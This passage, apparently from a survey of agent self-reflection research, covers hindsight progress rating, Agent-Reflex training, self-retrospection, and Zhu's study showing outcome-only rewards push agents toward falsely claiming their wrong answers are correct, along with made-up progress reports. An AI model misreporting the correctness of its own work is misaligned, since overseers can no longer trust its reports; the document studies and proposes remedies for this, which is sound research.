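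They then added examples in which the same model had rated each step after seeing how the attempt ended. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random ratings gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so part of the gain came from showing past attempts. The remaining gain suggests that a model judges progress better in hindsight. Ma and colleagues used this in a training method that rewards the agent when its estimates of progress agree with its later, better-informed ones. Adding this method to training raised the WebShop success rate of small Qwen models by up to 11.6 points.

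### What Agent-Reflex trains

The gap between 17.5% and 6.8% on VitaBench, which separates *Agent-Reflex* from prompted Reflexion, looks like a direct comparison of trained and prompted reflection. The training works as follows:

1. Agents attempt tasks in simulated services that sometimes return faults, such as timeouts.
2. An analyzer model compares successes with failures at the same task and writes rules for recovering from each kind of fault.
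3. The system restores a failed attempt to the point just before its first error, shows the model the matching rule, and lets it continue.
4. If the continuation succeeds, the system deletes the rule from the record and trains the model on the rest. The model learns to recover without being given the rule.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with some faults still included.

After training, the agent needs no reflection prompt. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, scored 11.4% on VitaBench, and adding Reflexion made it worse. *Agent-Reflex* attributes this to the critique being written by the same model that just failed. If a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, nothing in the prompt contradicts the failed plan, and the critique tends to repeat that plan.

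VitaBench has the longest tasks of the five benchmarks. On the other four, prompted Reflexion beat the untrained model, for example by 64.0% to 54.0% on ACEBench, and it raised the average over all five from 40.2% to 44.7%. Most of Agent-Reflex's lead on VitaBench can't be due to its training in reflection, because EnvScaler, which learned from similar simulated tasks without any examples of reflection, scored 15.8% there. Training in reflection seems to matter more on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, where Agent-Reflex scored 62.1% and EnvScaler 37.9%.

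### Learning from the reflection itself

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, kept Reflexion's written lesson but used it as training data. Their agent attempts a programming task, sees the available test results and explains what happened. The system then trains the model to predict only the words of that explanation, not the actions. The agent never sees the explanation again, so any benefit has to come through the changed weights.

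This training raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems, from 44.2% to 49.2%, a gain of 25 problems. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems took longer and reached 48.0%, only six problems fewer.

The method also made some progress on two tasks that the original model had failed 64 times out of 64. The trained model succeeded in 1.8% and 3.3% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind gets no signal when every attempt fails, because all the rewards are zero and there is nothing to compare, but an explanation of a failure can still contain information.

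### Why rewarding only the outcome discourages honest error reports

Reinforcement learning can improve an agent's answers while making its reports of whether they are correct less reliable. In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) studied agents that translate questions into database queries. The agent runs its query, looks at the result and states whether its answer is right (s = 1) or wrong (s = 0). The true outcome, r, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

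A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose two of four attempts succeed. The successes get +1 and the failures −1. One failed agent admitted that its answer was wrong and the other claimed success, but both get −1, so training discourages the honest admission as much as the false claim. An agent that solves the problem and wrongly doubts its answer gets +1, which reinforces the doubt.

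If the agent's admissions are informative, they occur mostly in failed attempts, so on balance training pushes them down. Zhu's remedy is to use the reward

r + α · 1(s = r),

which adds a small bonus α whenever the agent's report matches the outcome. With α = 0.1, an honest failure earns 0.1 and a dishonest one earns 0. The bonus needs no extra judge because training already requires the true outcome. Zhu sets it to zero for the last third of training so that the agent can concentrate on the task.

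The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last column is a calculation from Zhu's published averages.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | "Wrong" reports that were mistaken (%) | Wrong answers the agent admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 54.3 | 27 |
| Outcome reward only | 75.1 | 44.4 | 16 |
| With the bonus | 76.5 | 7.7 | 6 |

The drop from 27% to 16% supports Zhu's argument that outcome rewards suppress honest reports. The bonus almost eliminated false alarms, which is the result Zhu emphasizes, but the agent also flagged even fewer of its real errors. About three-quarters of its answers are right, so an agent that approves everything collects the bonus about as often. Of the answers the final agent approved, 22.4% were wrong, hardly below the 23.5% error rate for all its answers. A system that used this agent's own verdict to decide when to retry, as Reflexion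 does when it has no outside evaluator, would retry very rarely.

Zhu tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and only on database queries. Much larger models may report their errors better, but the flaw in the reward doesn't depend on model size.

### What an outside check still adds

A reasoning model with built-in reflection has the same limit as Self-Refine, because it can use only what it knows and what is in its context. On *RefineBench*, reasoning models gained at most 2.6 points from revising without feedback. Faulty feedback also hurts strong models. *Agent-Reflex* reports that on the customer-service tasks in AgentNoiseBench, which deliberately corrupts tool results, GPT-5.2 scored 81% with clean results and 61% with corrupted ones.

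A separate verifier can help a model write mathematical proofs. Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, and an open problem has no answer key. That leaves a loop in which a model writes a proof, something checks it, and the model revises. In Self-Refine, the model checks its own work, and ChatGPT missed most of its own errors in mathematics. A separately trained verifier, like that of Cobbe and colleagues, can detect signs of error missed by the model that wrote the solution.

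A formal proof checker such as Lean provides more information than an oracle label because, when it rejects a proof, it identifies a step that fails. The model has to write the proof in a language the checker can read, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. A model that checks proofs written in ordinary language can work on more problems, but it can approve a mistake or raise a false objection that leads the model writing the proof to spoil a correct one.

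Prompts can also get a model to use outside evidence without a new tool. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends telling Claude Fable 5 to check every claim in a progress report against a tool result from the session and to flag anything unverified. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The instruction gives the model specific evidence to compare its claims with, which a general request to look for mistakes does not.
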